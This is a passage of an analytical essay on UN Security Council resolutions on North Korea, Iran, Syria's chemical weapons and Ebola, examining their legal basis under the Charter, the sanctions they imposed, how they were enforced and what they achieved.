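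Governments could dispute whether Resolution 1695 was binding. Mutalov reports that both government representatives and legal scholars have read it as binding. *Security Council Resolution 1718 on North Korea's Nuclear Test* (Paulus and Müller, 2006) contrasts it with the binding resolution that followed three months later and notes that it lacked the determination Article 39 requires. The words "demands" and "requires" favor reading it as binding, since Article 25 can bind members even outside Chapter VII. But a government that wanted to keep trading could plausibly argue that it had no obligation to comply.

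On October 3, 2006, North Korea announced that it would test a nuclear weapon. Three days later the Council said in a presidential statement that a test would be a clear threat to international peace and security. North Korea carried out the test on October 9, with a yield of roughly a kiloton, less than a tenth that of the Hiroshima bomb. On October 14 all fifteen members voted for Resolution 1718.

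### Resolution 1718 as a worked example

Resolution 1718 follows the standard pattern of a Chapter VII resolution closely, so it is a good one to take apart.

The Council expressed its "gravest concern" at North Korea's claim to have tested a nuclear weapon. It relied on the claim because scientists had not yet confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

The preamble refers to the danger that the test posed to the region and to the NPT. Its last paragraph before the legal basis says that the test had increased tension "in the region and beyond", and that the Council was "determining therefore that there is a clear threat to international peace and security". This was the first Article 39 determination about North Korea's weapons, and the word "therefore" ties it to the tension that the test had caused.

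The Council combined the wording the United States wanted, "acting under Chapter VII", with the wording China and Russia wanted, "and taking measures under its Article 41".

The Council demanded that North Korea conduct no more nuclear tests or ballistic missile launches, retract its withdrawal from the NPT and return to the treaty. It decided that North Korea must abandon its nuclear weapons and "existing nuclear programmes" in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible manner", and must give the IAEA more access than the treaty requires. North Korea also had to give up its missiles and any other weapons of mass destruction. Fry points out that "existing nuclear programmes" appears to cover civilian nuclear power as well as weapons, so the Council took away a right that the NPT calls inalienable.

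The embargo required all states to stop supplying North Korea with heavy arms such as tanks, combat aircraft and warships, along with listed nuclear and missile goods, related training, and luxury goods. It also barred North Korea from exporting the banned weapons and technology. States had to freeze the assets of people and companies named for supporting the programs, and bar the named individuals from traveling.

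A committee of all fifteen Council members would name the people and companies subject to the asset freeze, and rule on exceptions. It named nobody for two and a half years, so the freeze had no targets until April 24, 2009, when the committee listed three companies after North Korea had launched a long-range rocket.

Paulus and Müller notice that the Council's tone changed between 1991 and 2006. In 1991 it ordered Iraq to "accept" disarmament and to "agree" not to acquire nuclear weapons, as if Iraq were making a bargain. In 2006 it simply said what North Korea "shall" do. The Council also demanded for the first time under Chapter VII that a state join a particular treaty. Paulus and Müller think it had never asked a state to do so before, but it had urged India and Pakistan to join the NPT in 1998.

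### Why China and Russia insisted on Article 41

The Council adopted Resolution 1718 three years after the Iraq war began. The United States and the United Kingdom had justified that war with earlier Chapter VII resolutions. If Resolution 1718 had cited Chapter VII alone, someone might later have claimed that it implied a right to use force.

The Council cited Article 41, which covers only measures "not involving the use of armed force". This ruled out air strikes and a naval blockade, which the Charter lists under Article 42. The Council added that "further decisions will be required" if more measures became necessary. Paulus and Müller read the two passages together as a deliberate attempt to avoid another dispute like the one over Iraq. There was also no suspended permission to use force that could be revived, apart from the Council's 1950 recommendation to help South Korea repel an invasion,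 which had nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

Despite the reference to Article 41, Article 51 would still have permitted self-defense if North Korea had attacked South Korea or Japan. The Council could also still authorize force later, but China or Russia could veto any such proposal. All the major sanctions resolutions on North Korea through 2017 repeat the reference to Article 41.

### A threat does not have to be an illegal act

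North Korea had an arguable case in 2006 that it had left the NPT. Even if the three-month notice period had to restart in January 2003, it ended that April, three and a half years before the nuclear test. Mutalov thinks North Korea's reasons for withdrawing were not good enough, while Paulus and Müller argue that the treaty leaves the decision to the withdrawing state, subject only to good faith, and provides no procedure for checking it.

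The Council never settled whether North Korea was still a party to the NPT. Its demand that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" suggests that it was, but the next paragraph's demand that it "return" to the treaty suggests that it was not. If a threat to the peace had to be a breach of law, the Council would have had to choose between these readings before acting. Instead, it determined that the danger and tension created by the test threatened the peace, and it imposed the NPT's obligations through the resolution itself. Paulus and Müller call the result an "NPT-like" regime. It is stricter than the treaty because a state can withdraw from the NPT but not from a Council resolution.

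This case has a weakness as a precedent because North Korea had broken its obligations as well as alarmed its neighbors. The IAEA had found it in violation of its inspection agreement while it was still a member of the NPT, and the Council condemned the test as a "flagrant disregard" of earlier resolutions. The Council later affirmed in Resolution 1887 of 2009, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces, that a state remains responsible for violations committed before it leaves the NPT.

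The missile program is a clearer example. As Mutalov notes, no treaty or customary rule forbids states from testing missiles, and North Korea had not joined the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement that urges restraint. It had broken a pledge to stop launching missiles, but the pledge was not a treaty. The Council nevertheless ordered North Korea to abandon its ballistic missiles altogether.

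North Korea's ambassador, Pak Gil Yon, rejected Resolution 1718 as soon as the Council adopted it. He accused the Council of double standards for ignoring American threats, which North Korea gave as its reason for building the bomb, and walked out. There was also a legal objection, which a less isolated state might have pressed harder. International law limits a country's arms only by rules it has accepted, and North Korea had withdrawn its acceptance of the NPT. According to this objection, states are sovereign equals, so the Council's fifteen members cannot order another state back into a treaty.

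The reply is that North Korea had accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN in 1991. Paulus and Müller add that making a state follow the non-proliferation rules does not violate the UN's Purposes and Principles. They give more weight to the objection that the Council may deal with a crisis but not impose a permanent settlement of a dispute. They answer that the Council was responding to a concrete danger and had left the wider settlement to the six-party talks.

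These replies answer the objection about consent but not the complaint about double standards. That complaint is politically fair, since the permanent members had carried out about two thousand nuclear tests among them and the Council had not imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in 1998, but Article 39 does not require the Council to be consistent.

In 2009 North Korea defended a rocket launch on more technical grounds. It said the rocket would carry a satellite, and shortly before the launch it joined the Outer Space Treaty, which makes space free for all states to explore and use. Resolution 1718 had banned the launch of "a ballistic missile", and a satellite launcher is arguably not one, though it uses much the same technology. On April 13 the Council said the launch had contravened the resolution. That June, Resolution 1874 removed the ambiguity by banning "any launch using ballistic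 missile technology". After that, the freedom to use space gave North Korea little legal help, because its obligations under the UN Charter took precedence.

### Tighter sanctions

The Council added new measures after most of the later nuclear tests and some of the missile launches. The table gives the main steps.

| Resolution | Trigger | Main new measures | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1874, June 12, 2009 | Second nuclear test, May 25 | Ban on all North Korean arms exports and nearly all arms imports; wider cargo inspections; a panel of experts to investigate violations | 15–0 |
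| 2094, March 7, 2013 | Third nuclear test, February 12 | Compulsory inspection of suspicious cargo in states' own territory; duty to block financial services and bulk cash that could help the programs | 15–0 |
| 2270, March 2, 2016 | Fourth nuclear test, January 6, and a rocket launch | Inspection of all cargo to and from North Korea; limits on coal and iron exports; ban on gold and rare-earth exports and on most aviation fuel | 15–0 |
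| 2321, November 30, 2016 | Fifth nuclear test, September 9 | Annual cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc exports | 15–0 |
| 2371, August 5, 2017 | Two tests of intercontinental missiles in July | Complete ban on coal, iron, lead and seafood exports; no increase in workers abroad | 15–0 |
| 2375, September 11, 2017 | Sixth nuclear test, September 3 | Ban on textile exports; cap on refined oil of 2 million barrels a year from 2018; crude oil held at its existing level | 15–0 |
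| 2397, December 22, 2017 | Intercontinental missile test in late November | Refined oil cap cut to 500,000 barrels a year; crude capped at 4 million barrels; North Korean workers abroad to return within two years | 15–0 |

For ten years the Council mostly tried to keep weapons, technology and luxuries out of North Korea. From 2016 it also tried to cut the country's income. Coal alone brought in about $1.2 billion in 2016, or 40 percent of export revenue. The Council also ordered that North Korean workers abroad be sent home. Mutalov cites figures of nearly 50,000 in China and about 30,000 in Russia, and says the government reportedly took about $500 million from overseas workers' earnings.

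China and Russia voted for all of this. Mutalov says the change happened because North Korea's weapons had become much more capable and the Trump administration wanted heavier sanctions that it could trade away in negotiations. China also voted this way because the United States and its allies could use each test to justify more military deployments near China's borders, such as the missile defense system that American forces installed in South Korea in 2017.

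### Stopping ships

Enforcing a ban on cargo requires inspecting ships. In 2006 the United States wanted the right to inspect vessels without the consent of the state whose flag they flew. In Resolution 1718 the Council only called on states to take "cooperative action", including inspections, in line with their own laws and international law. The American ambassador, John Bolton, described this as building on the Proliferation Security Initiative. China had reservations even about the weaker wording. Paulus and Müller conclude that the clause can hardly justify boarding a foreign ship on the high seas without the flag state's consent.

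In Resolution 1874, the Council called on states to inspect suspicious vessels on the high seas "with the consent of the flag State". If the flag state refused, it had to direct the ship to a convenient port for inspection. Other states also had to deny fuel and supplies to suspicious North Korean ships. Security Council Report says that the Council "authorised" the inspections on the high seas, which makes the rule sound stronger than it was.

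In May 2011 an American destroyer at sea intercepted the *Light*, a Belize-flagged cargo ship that the United States suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar. Belize agreed to an inspection, but the captain refused to let the Americans aboard. They did not board by force, and the ship eventually returned to North Korea. Governments had much more freedom to stop and search ships in their own waters. In July 2013 Panama stopped the North Korean freighter *Chong Chon Gang* near the canal and found two Cuban fighter jets and other weapons under its cargo of sugar.

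The United States tried again in September 2017 with a draft that would have authorized force, letting navies use "all necessary measures" to inspect certain ships on the high seas. That provision was dropped during negotiations. Resolution 2375 kept the consent rule, but if the flag state neither agreed to an inspection nor sent the ship to port, the sanctions committee would consider blacklisting the vessel. If it did, the flag state would have to deregister it. Under Resolution 2397, states with reasonable grounds to suspect sanctions violations had to seize ships in their ports and could seize them in their territorial waters, but boarding a ship on the high seas still required the flag state's consent.

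### What the sanctions achieved

North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. Outside estimates of the last explosion mostly range from about 100 to 250 kilotons, at least a hundred times the power of the first. North Korea said this device was a hydrogen bomb. It had made the same claim about the January 2016 test, but most experts did not believe it because the blast was too small. By the end of 2017, North Korea had also tested a missile that appeared able to reach most of the United States. The sanctions had failed to achieve the complete disarmament that the Council had ordered.

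The sanctions did much more damage to trade, once the Council began to target it. South Korea's trade promotion agency estimated North Korea's exports at about $2.8 billion in 2016, $1.8 billion in 2017 and $240 million in 2018, the first full year under the toughest measures. Imports held steady in 2017 and fell by about a third in 2018.

These figures cover only recorded trade, and some of the missing trade had continued through smuggling. The Council's panel of experts, which a Russian veto ended in 2024, reported that North Korea earned nearly $200 million from banned exports in the first nine months of 2017. Its ships switched off their tracking signals and sailed with false papers. In October 2017 the *Lighthouse Winmore*, a tanker registered in Hong Kong, transferred about 600 tonnes of refined oil to a North Korean vessel at sea, and South Korea later seized the tanker. Even so, smuggling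 on the scale the panel found would have replaced only a fraction of the lost exports.

Much trade continued legally under exceptions in the resolutions. Resolution 2270 let states keep buying coal for "livelihood purposes", meaning trade that supported ordinary people and did not fund the weapons. China's purchases rose to about 22 million tonnes in 2016. They fell sharply only after the Council replaced the exception with a fixed cap and China suspended imports in February 2017. China accounted for around nine-tenths of North Korea's trade, so the effect of the sanctions depended largely on China's willingness to enforce them.

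The Council imposed severe sanctions only after North Korea had tested four or five bombs, and no one can say how it would have responded to a coal ban in 2006. The six tests therefore do not prove that sanctions cannot stop a determined government. Because the Council tightened sanctions in response to the tests, the increase in both does not show that pressure made North Korea speed up. The earlier measures may have raised the cost of foreign parts, but there is no reliable estimate of how much they delayed the program, if at all.

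In April 2018 the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, and two months later he met President Trump in Singapore. Kim said North Korea no longer needed the tests because it had finished fitting nuclear warheads to its missiles. Supporters of the sanctions could instead point to the collapse in exports as the reason for the halt.

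## Iran, from the first demand to the nuclear deal, 2006 to 2015

When the Security Council first gave Iran orders, in July 2006, Iran belonged to the NPT, had no nuclear weapon and had never tested one. Its government said its nuclear program was entirely peaceful. The dispute was mainly about uranium enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent and bombs use about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. The Council had to decide how to respond to Iran's enrichment program when nobody outside Iran could establish its purpose.

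### How the inspectors' findings reached the Council

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. The following year it emerged that Iran had concealed nuclear activities for 18 years, in breach of its obligations (UN News, *Security Council imposes sanctions on Iran over uranium enrichment*, 2006). Iran then agreed to suspend enrichment while it negotiated with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. According to Reed's *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims* (2006), Iran kept to the suspension only intermittently at first, and broke it on August 10, 2005, by removing the IAEA's seals from a uranium conversion plant at Esfahan.

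The next month the IAEA's 35-member board found that Iran's past failures to report material and facilities amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. Twenty-two governments voted for the finding, Venezuela voted against, and twelve, including China and Russia, abstained. The agency's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the board did not vote to do so until February 4, 2006. That vote was 27 to 3, with China and Russia in favor. In response, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement giving inspectors wider access, which it had signed in 2003 but never ratified.

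The board had found concealment, but not a bomb program. Fry points out that the IAEA had not accused Iran of diverting nuclear material to military use, and he suggests that the fears might have been exaggerated. But they had some basis, since the IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated effort on nuclear explosives before the end of 2003, and that some of the work had continued until 2009. It also concluded that this work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies. The Council therefore imposed all its sanctions after the main weapons effort had stopped, while Iran was expanding the enrichment plant that could have supplied a later one.

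### A voluntary step becomes an order

On March 29, 2006, the Council asked Iran in a presidential statement to resume its suspension of uranium enrichment. Iran refused, and on July 31 the Council adopted Resolution 1696 by fourteen votes to one. Qatar voted against it because there was a war in Lebanon and Iran had asked for only three more weeks to answer an offer from the five permanent members and Germany. The text and speeches appear in the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006).

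The Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing (the extraction of plutonium from used fuel), including research and development. It said it was acting under Article 40 of the Charter "in order to make mandatory the suspension required by the IAEA".

The IAEA had not legally required a suspension. Spies and Burroughs (2006), in *Commentary on Security Council*, observe that its board had only deemed the step "necessary" for building confidence, and had itself called such measures voluntary and not legally binding. They doubt that the board had the power to go further. Reed thought Resolution 1696 settled the matter against Iran, but agrees that Iran had been right about the law until then. Neither the NPT nor the IAEA's statute allows the agency to order a state to stop enriching uranium, so the duty to suspend came from the Council.

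Article 40 was a slightly shaky basis for the order. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether provisional measures bind states, and *The Security Council and Measures Not Involving the Use of Force* gives one reason for doubt: Article 39 refers to measures under Articles 41 and 42 but does not mention Article 40. In this case, the words "make mandatory" left little doubt that the Council meant the order to bind Iran. China, which was more reluctant to press Iran than any other permanent member except Russia, reminded Iran in the debate that Article 25 obliges members to carry out Council resolutions. The Council removed any remaining doubt in December, when it repeated the order in Resolution 1737 with the word "decides".

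Fry goes further and argues that the Council also bound Iran to the Additional Protocol, which it "called upon" Iran to follow. American and British statements support this reading, but the resolution's wording does not. In paragraph 8 of Resolution 1737, the Council "decides" that Iran shall give the IAEA the access it requests and, in the same sentence, "calls upon" Iran to ratify the protocol, so the drafters evidently chose each verb deliberately.

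### Iran's treaty right

Iran's main legal objection was that Article IV of the NPT recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Its ambassador, Javad Zarif, told the Council that the suspension order violated the treaty and that Iran was being punished for using its rights, while states outside the NPT received nuclear cooperation agreements. He also noted that the IAEA had been unable to rule out undeclared activities in 45 other countries, 14 of them European.

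Reed replies that Article 103 puts Charter duties above treaty rights, so the Council could suspend the Article IV right whatever its scope. That is correct, and the Council had already done the same to Iraq in 1991. The NPT itself also supports a narrower reply, because the right must be exercised in conformity with the treaty's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons, a condition the Council recalled in the preamble. The Council's order was also temporary by its own terms, and Russia called it an interim measure to last until the questions were resolved.

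The comparison with 45 other countries was a fair reason not to treat a lack of assurance as evidence of guilt. But few of those countries had hidden an enrichment program for 18 years, so it was reasonable to ask more of Iran.

### Four years of sanctions

Iran kept enriching, and the Council moved from Article 40 to Article 41.

| Resolution | Vote | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1737, December 23, 2006 | 15–0 | Ban on supplying goods for enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work and missiles; asset freeze on named people and companies; order to stop work on the Arak reactor |
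| 1747, March 24, 2007 | 15–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more names on the asset freeze |
| 1803, March 3, 2008 | 14–0, Indonesia abstaining | Travel ban on some named individuals; wider ban on dual-use goods; call to inspect suspicious cargo on two Iranian carriers |
| 1929, June 9, 2010 | 12–2, Brazil and Turkey against, Lebanon abstaining | Ban on selling Iran tanks, warships, combat aircraft and other heavy arms; ban on activity related to nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; no new enrichment plants; a panel of experts |

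In September 2008 the Council also adopted Resolution 1835, which repeated the earlier demands and added no sanctions.

These measures were narrower than the later ones against North Korea. The Council never banned Iranian oil exports. Some of the wider economic provisions were requests. The Arms Control Association's *Security Council Broadens Iran Sanctions* notes that the 2007 clauses on new loans to the government and arms sales to Iran were not legally binding.

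Brazil and Turkey, which cast the two votes against Resolution 1929, thought they had found a way to resolve the dispute. On May 17, 2010, they had persuaded Iran to agree to send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium to Turkey in return for fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. In the debate recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Additional Sanctions on Iran* (2010), they said that sanctions would waste this opportunity. Others replied that the deal did not restrict enrichment. Iran had begun enriching uranium to 20 percent, which takes most of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and had kept a second enrichment plant near Qom secret until September 2009.

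### The missing finding

The Council never expressly determined in Resolutions 1696, 1737, 1747, 1803 or 1929 that Iran's nuclear program was a threat to the peace. In the preambles, it expressed concern about the program's "proliferation risks", recalled its "primary responsibility" for international peace and security, and then invoked Article 40 or Article 41. In Resolution 1718, on North Korea, it had determined that there was "a clear threat to international peace and security". The same fifteen governments adopted Resolution 1737 only ten weeks later, so they must have omitted the determination deliberately.

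The drafting history supports that conclusion. Spies and Burroughs report that earlier drafts of Resolution 1696 described the Council as mindful of the threat from Iran's program and cited Article 39. The sponsors removed the citation, reportedly because Russia wanted to make it harder to claim authority to use force later. After the vote, Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that any further measures under the resolution excluded military force. Tanzania said it had voted yes essentially for that reason.

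In 2010 the Council added a sentence to the preamble of Resolution 1929 stressing that "nothing in this resolution compels States" to take steps beyond the resolution's terms, "including the use of force or the threat of force". Read literally, the sentence is weaker than its reputation, because it does not forbid states to use force and only makes clear that the resolution does not require them to. Two safeguards already used in Resolution 1718, the reference to Article 41 and the requirement of "further decisions", gave better protection against another dispute like the one over Iraq.

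The missing finding may not matter legally, because it can be read as implied. On this reading, a Council that invokes Article 41 must have made an Article 39 determination, since Article 41 measures depend on one. Reed takes this view even of Resolution 1696, saying that the Council determined a threat simply by adopting it. John Bolton, the American ambassador, had said a few days before the vote that binding resolutions did not need a magic formula.

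The other reading is that the Council deliberately made no finding. At the UN Security Council's *5612th meeting* (2006), Qatar voted for sanctions after saying that it had no suspicions about the peaceful nature of Iran's program, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the Council made a finding without stating it. The American representative said at the same meeting that Iran's pursuit of a weapons capability was "a grave threat". The text's vagueness probably allowed both countries to vote for it.

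If the Council made no determination, the sanctions are open to challenge. In the discussion under Arms Control Law's *Reforming UN Security Council Nuclear Sanctions Practice* (2014), Tyler Cullis wrote that enforcement measures without a determination were arguably *ultra vires*, or beyond the Council's powers. Spies and Burroughs mention a possible defense, that Article 25 lets the Council bind states without a determination under Chapter VII. That might support an order to Iran, but it is harder to use it to justify an embargo, which the Charter provides for in Article 41.

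The second reading is right about what the diplomats meant to write, but the first is probably right about the legal effect. The Council cited Chapter VII, used the language of decision and imposed measures that only Chapter VII provides for. Governments across the world applied the sanctions as binding law, and a court would be unlikely to void them because one sentence was missing. But the omission weakens Iran as a precedent. Iran had no bomb and had invaded nobody, so these binding measures are the closest the Council has come to acting against a weapons capability alone, yet it declined to say explicitly that the capability threatened the peace.

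Spies and Burroughs also argued that a finding would have been unjustified in 2006 because Iran was several years from having enough material for one weapon. They were applying the test of imminence from the law of self-defense, but the Council could reasonably have thought that those years were the best time to act.

### What the Council left to the inspectors

For Iran, the Council relied on the IAEA at every stage, whereas it had created its own inspectorate for most of Iraq's weapons. It demanded that Iran take steps the agency's board had listed. The agency was to verify the suspension and report within a fixed time, which was 60 days under Resolution 1737, and the Council promised to review the sanctions based on that report. In Resolution 1929, it promised to end most of the sanctions once it determined that Iran had met all its obligations, "as confirmed by the IAEA Board of Governors".

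This arrangement gave a divided Council an account of the facts that did not come from American intelligence, which the Iraq war had discredited. Russia described support for the IAEA as the main purpose of Resolution 1737. Iran tried to dismiss the case as Western hostility, but the agency's standing made that harder.

The Council's reliance on the International Atomic Energy Agency also had drawbacks. The agency's board is made up of governments, and its votes on Iran were political as well as technical. Inspectors could measure enriched uranium to the kilogram at declared plants but had no comparable way to measure Iran's intentions. Iran could also retaliate against the agency for reporting it to the Council, as it did in February 2006 by withdrawing the wider access that inspectors needed to answer the Council's questions.

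### Centrifuges and uranium under sanctions

When the Council adopted Resolution 1696, Iran had one linked group of 164 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz. Iran had about 3,000 centrifuges by November 2007, according to the IAEA's reports. At the time of Resolution 1929 it had installed about 8,500, though fewer than half were enriching. By November 2013 it had installed about 19,000, with about 10,000 of them working.

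Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, also grew, from about 2.4 tonnes in May 2010 to more than 7 tonnes in November 2013. By then Iran also had nearly 200 kilograms of the gas enriched to 20 percent, after converting much of what it had made at that level into other material.

Iran did not obey the order to suspend, but it is harder to say whether its nuclear program would have expanded faster without the embargo. Nearly all its working centrifuges used an inefficient design from the 1970s, and the UN's panel of experts reported in 2012 that sanctions were slowing purchases of some critical items. Sabotage also played a part, since the Stuxnet computer worm appears to have wrecked about a thousand centrifuges in 2009 and 2010.

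The pressure that mattered most came from outside the Council. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled oil payments. Iran's crude exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to little more than 1 million in 2013. The Council had helped indirectly. In the preamble to Resolution 1929, it noted the "potential connection" between Iran's energy revenues and its nuclear program, and Western governments could cite that passage when they imposed sanctions beyond those the Council required. In June 2013 Iranians elected as president Hassan Rouhani, who had promised to end the country's isolation. Under an interim agreement that November, Iran stopped expanding its nuclear program and stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent.

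The United States also compromised. The Council had demanded for seven years that Iran suspend all enrichment, but the United States now accepted that Iran would keep a limited enrichment program. It is doubtful that sanctions alone would have produced a deal.

### The 2015 deal

On July 14, 2015, Iran and the six powers concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran agreed to cut its installed centrifuges to about 6,100 for ten years, with 5,060 enriching. For fifteen years it would not enrich uranium above 3.67 percent, keep more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, or enrich any uranium at the plant near Qom. It would also remove the core of the Arak reactor and apply the Additional Protocol again. The American government estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to a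 year.

The Council unanimously endorsed the deal six days later in Resolution 2231. The old sanctions ended on January 16, 2016, when the IAEA reported that Iran had carried out its first commitments, which included shipping about eleven tonnes of low-enriched material to Russia. Some limits on arms and missiles remained for a few more years. The Council had decided in 2010 that Iran "shall not" work on missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons, but in Resolution 2231 it only "called upon" Iran not to do so.

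### How snapback works

The Western governments had a problem with lifting the sanctions. If Iran cheated, they would need a new resolution to bring the sanctions back, and Russia or China could veto it. But Russia did not want sanctions to return without a Council vote. The negotiators' solution, in paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231, was to keep the vote and reverse the question. The procedure runs as follows:

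1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance" by another participant.
2. A period of 30 days begins. If no Council member has proposed a resolution to continue the sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on continuing the relief. The draft needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.
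4. If the draft passes, the relief continues.
5. If the Council adopts no such resolution in time, the six old resolutions, from 1696 to 1929, apply again from the end of the thirtieth day.

Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, calls this a "reverse veto". It could only end Iran's sanctions relief, whereas an ordinary veto would have blocked new sanctions. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* describes a permanent member proposing the draft and then vetoing it, but the resolution does not require either step. Germany could start the process without a seat on the Council, and the draft would also fail if it received fewer than nine votes.

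Snapback was powerful partly because it required little proof. In 2006, the case against Iran had to pass through the inspectors and the IAEA's board before it reached the Council. Under Resolution 2231, a complaining government needed only to state its belief, and no technical body had to agree. The JCPOA also had a slower procedure, in which a joint commission, then foreign ministers, then an advisory board would consider a complaint, for up to fifty days if they took it in turn. Paragraph 11 does not expressly require those steps before a government notifies the Council, which left room for argument over whether a government could skip them.

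Resolution 2231 was also unclear about which states could trigger snapback. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to trigger snapback in 2020, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt, and the sanctions did not return.

Another weakness of snapback was that it would restore all six earlier resolutions together, whether Iran had committed a modest breach or was rushing to build a bomb. Iran had warned in the JCPOA that it would treat their return as grounds to stop performing its commitments. The other parties therefore had a reason not to use snapback until they thought the deal was lost anyway.

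The snapback power would expire with Resolution 2231 on October 18, 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, unless the old resolutions had already returned. France, Germany and the United Kingdom started the snapback procedure on August 28, 2025, 51 days before that date.

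## Chemical weapons, Ebola and climate change, 2013 to 2021

The Security Council invoked Chapter VII in its sanctions on Iran but never expressly found a threat to the peace. In 2013 it expressly found such a threat in the case of Syria's chemical weapons, without citing Chapter VII as its legal basis. In 2014 it called the scale of the Ebola epidemic a threat to the peace, although no government or armed group had caused the epidemic. In 2021 Russia vetoed a draft resolution on climate change that asked for much less than such a finding.

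### Syria's chemical weapons

On August 21, 2013, more than two years into Syria's civil war, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The United States and France blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and threatened air strikes, which the Council had not authorized. Russia, Assad's ally, blamed the rebels. On September 14 the American and Russian foreign ministers agreed that Syria would instead give up its chemical arsenal under international supervision. Syria filed its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

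All fifteen members of the UN Security Council sponsored and voted for *Resolution 2118 (2013)* on September 27, 2013. Its preamble determined that the use of chemical weapons in Syria threatened international peace and security, and its first numbered paragraph said the same of "the use of chemical weapons anywhere". US Secretary of State John Kerry told the Council's *7038th meeting* (2013) that the Council was declaring this for the first time.

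This general finding covers the use of chemical weapons, not their possession. On possession, the Council only repeated its earlier statement that proliferation is a threat. Syria had held chemical weapons for decades, and the Council had never ordered it to give them up. Resolution 2118, like the disarmament of Iraq, is therefore weak precedent for acting against a weapons program when its owner has never used the weapons.

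The finding that the use of chemical weapons "anywhere" threatens international peace saves the Council a step, but its members still have to agree to act. In March 2018 the United Kingdom accused Russia of using a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The Council debated the accusation and adopted nothing. Luxembourg's foreign minister had thought the word "anywhere" would let the Council take up any future chemical attack automatically.

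### A binding order without Chapter VII

The Council ordered Syria not to use, produce, stockpile or keep chemical weapons, and to give inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site. It also made the OPCW's timetable binding. Syria had until November 1, 2013, to destroy its production equipment and until mid-2014 to eliminate everything else. The Council authorized other states to acquire, transport and destroy the weapons. They needed permission because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone.

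In the resolution, the Council reminded members of their duty under Article 25 instead of using the phrase "Acting under Chapter VII". Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council that the resolution "does not fall under Chapter VII". Kerry called it legally binding, and the British foreign secretary, William Hague, called it "legally binding and enforceable".

Both descriptions of the text are defensible. The key paragraphs open with "decides", which can bind states under Article 25 alone. Russia had made it harder for anyone to claim, as the United States and Britain had in 2003, that the Council had already authorized force, but it had not weakened Syria's obligations. One could still argue that the Council uses Chapter VII whenever it finds a threat and orders a country to disarm, even if it does not say so, but this question had no practical importance because Syria had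 consented.

In paragraph 21, the Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria did not comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. The Council named no measures, so imposing any would require another resolution, which Russia could veto. Lavrov added that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". Two years later, the negotiators of the Iran deal avoided the veto problem with snapback, which allowed UN sanctions to return without a new resolution.

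### What Syria gave up

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. It put its declared production equipment out of use by the November deadline, and the last declared chemicals left the country on June 23, 2014. The American ship *Cape Ray* neutralized about 600 tonnes at sea that summer, and plants in several countries handled the rest. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that the destruction was complete, about eighteen months late.

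This was a remarkable result in the middle of a war, though the Council was not solely responsible for it. France's foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, attributed Syria's change of course to the threat of air strikes. The OPCW also never accepted that Syria's declaration was complete.

The attacks continued. In 2016 investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that Syrian government helicopters had dropped chlorine, a common industrial chemical, on three towns in 2014 and 2015. In paragraph 21, the Council had promised measures in such a case. On February 28, 2017, nine Council members voted to freeze the assets of people and organizations linked to the attacks and to ban helicopter sales to Syria, but Russia and China vetoed the draft. Five weeks later a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base, again without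 the Council's authorization. Russia, which disputed the investigators' evidence, blocked the renewal of their mandate that autumn, and the Council never imposed the promised measures on Assad's government.

### An epidemic as a threat to the peace

By mid-September 2014 an outbreak of Ebola, a virus that causes an often fatal fever, had infected more than 5,500 people, mostly in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and killed over 2,500. Cases were doubling about every three weeks. On September 18 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, whose text and debate appear in the United Nations' *With Spread of Ebola Outpacing Response, Security Council Adopts Resolution 2177 (2014)* (2014). The American ambassador, Samantha Power, said that 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution, more than any earlier one.

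The Council determined that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. It explained in the preceding paragraph of the preamble that the outbreak was undermining the stability of the worst-hit countries, could reverse their recovery from war, and might lead to "civil unrest, social tensions and a deterioration of the political and security climate".

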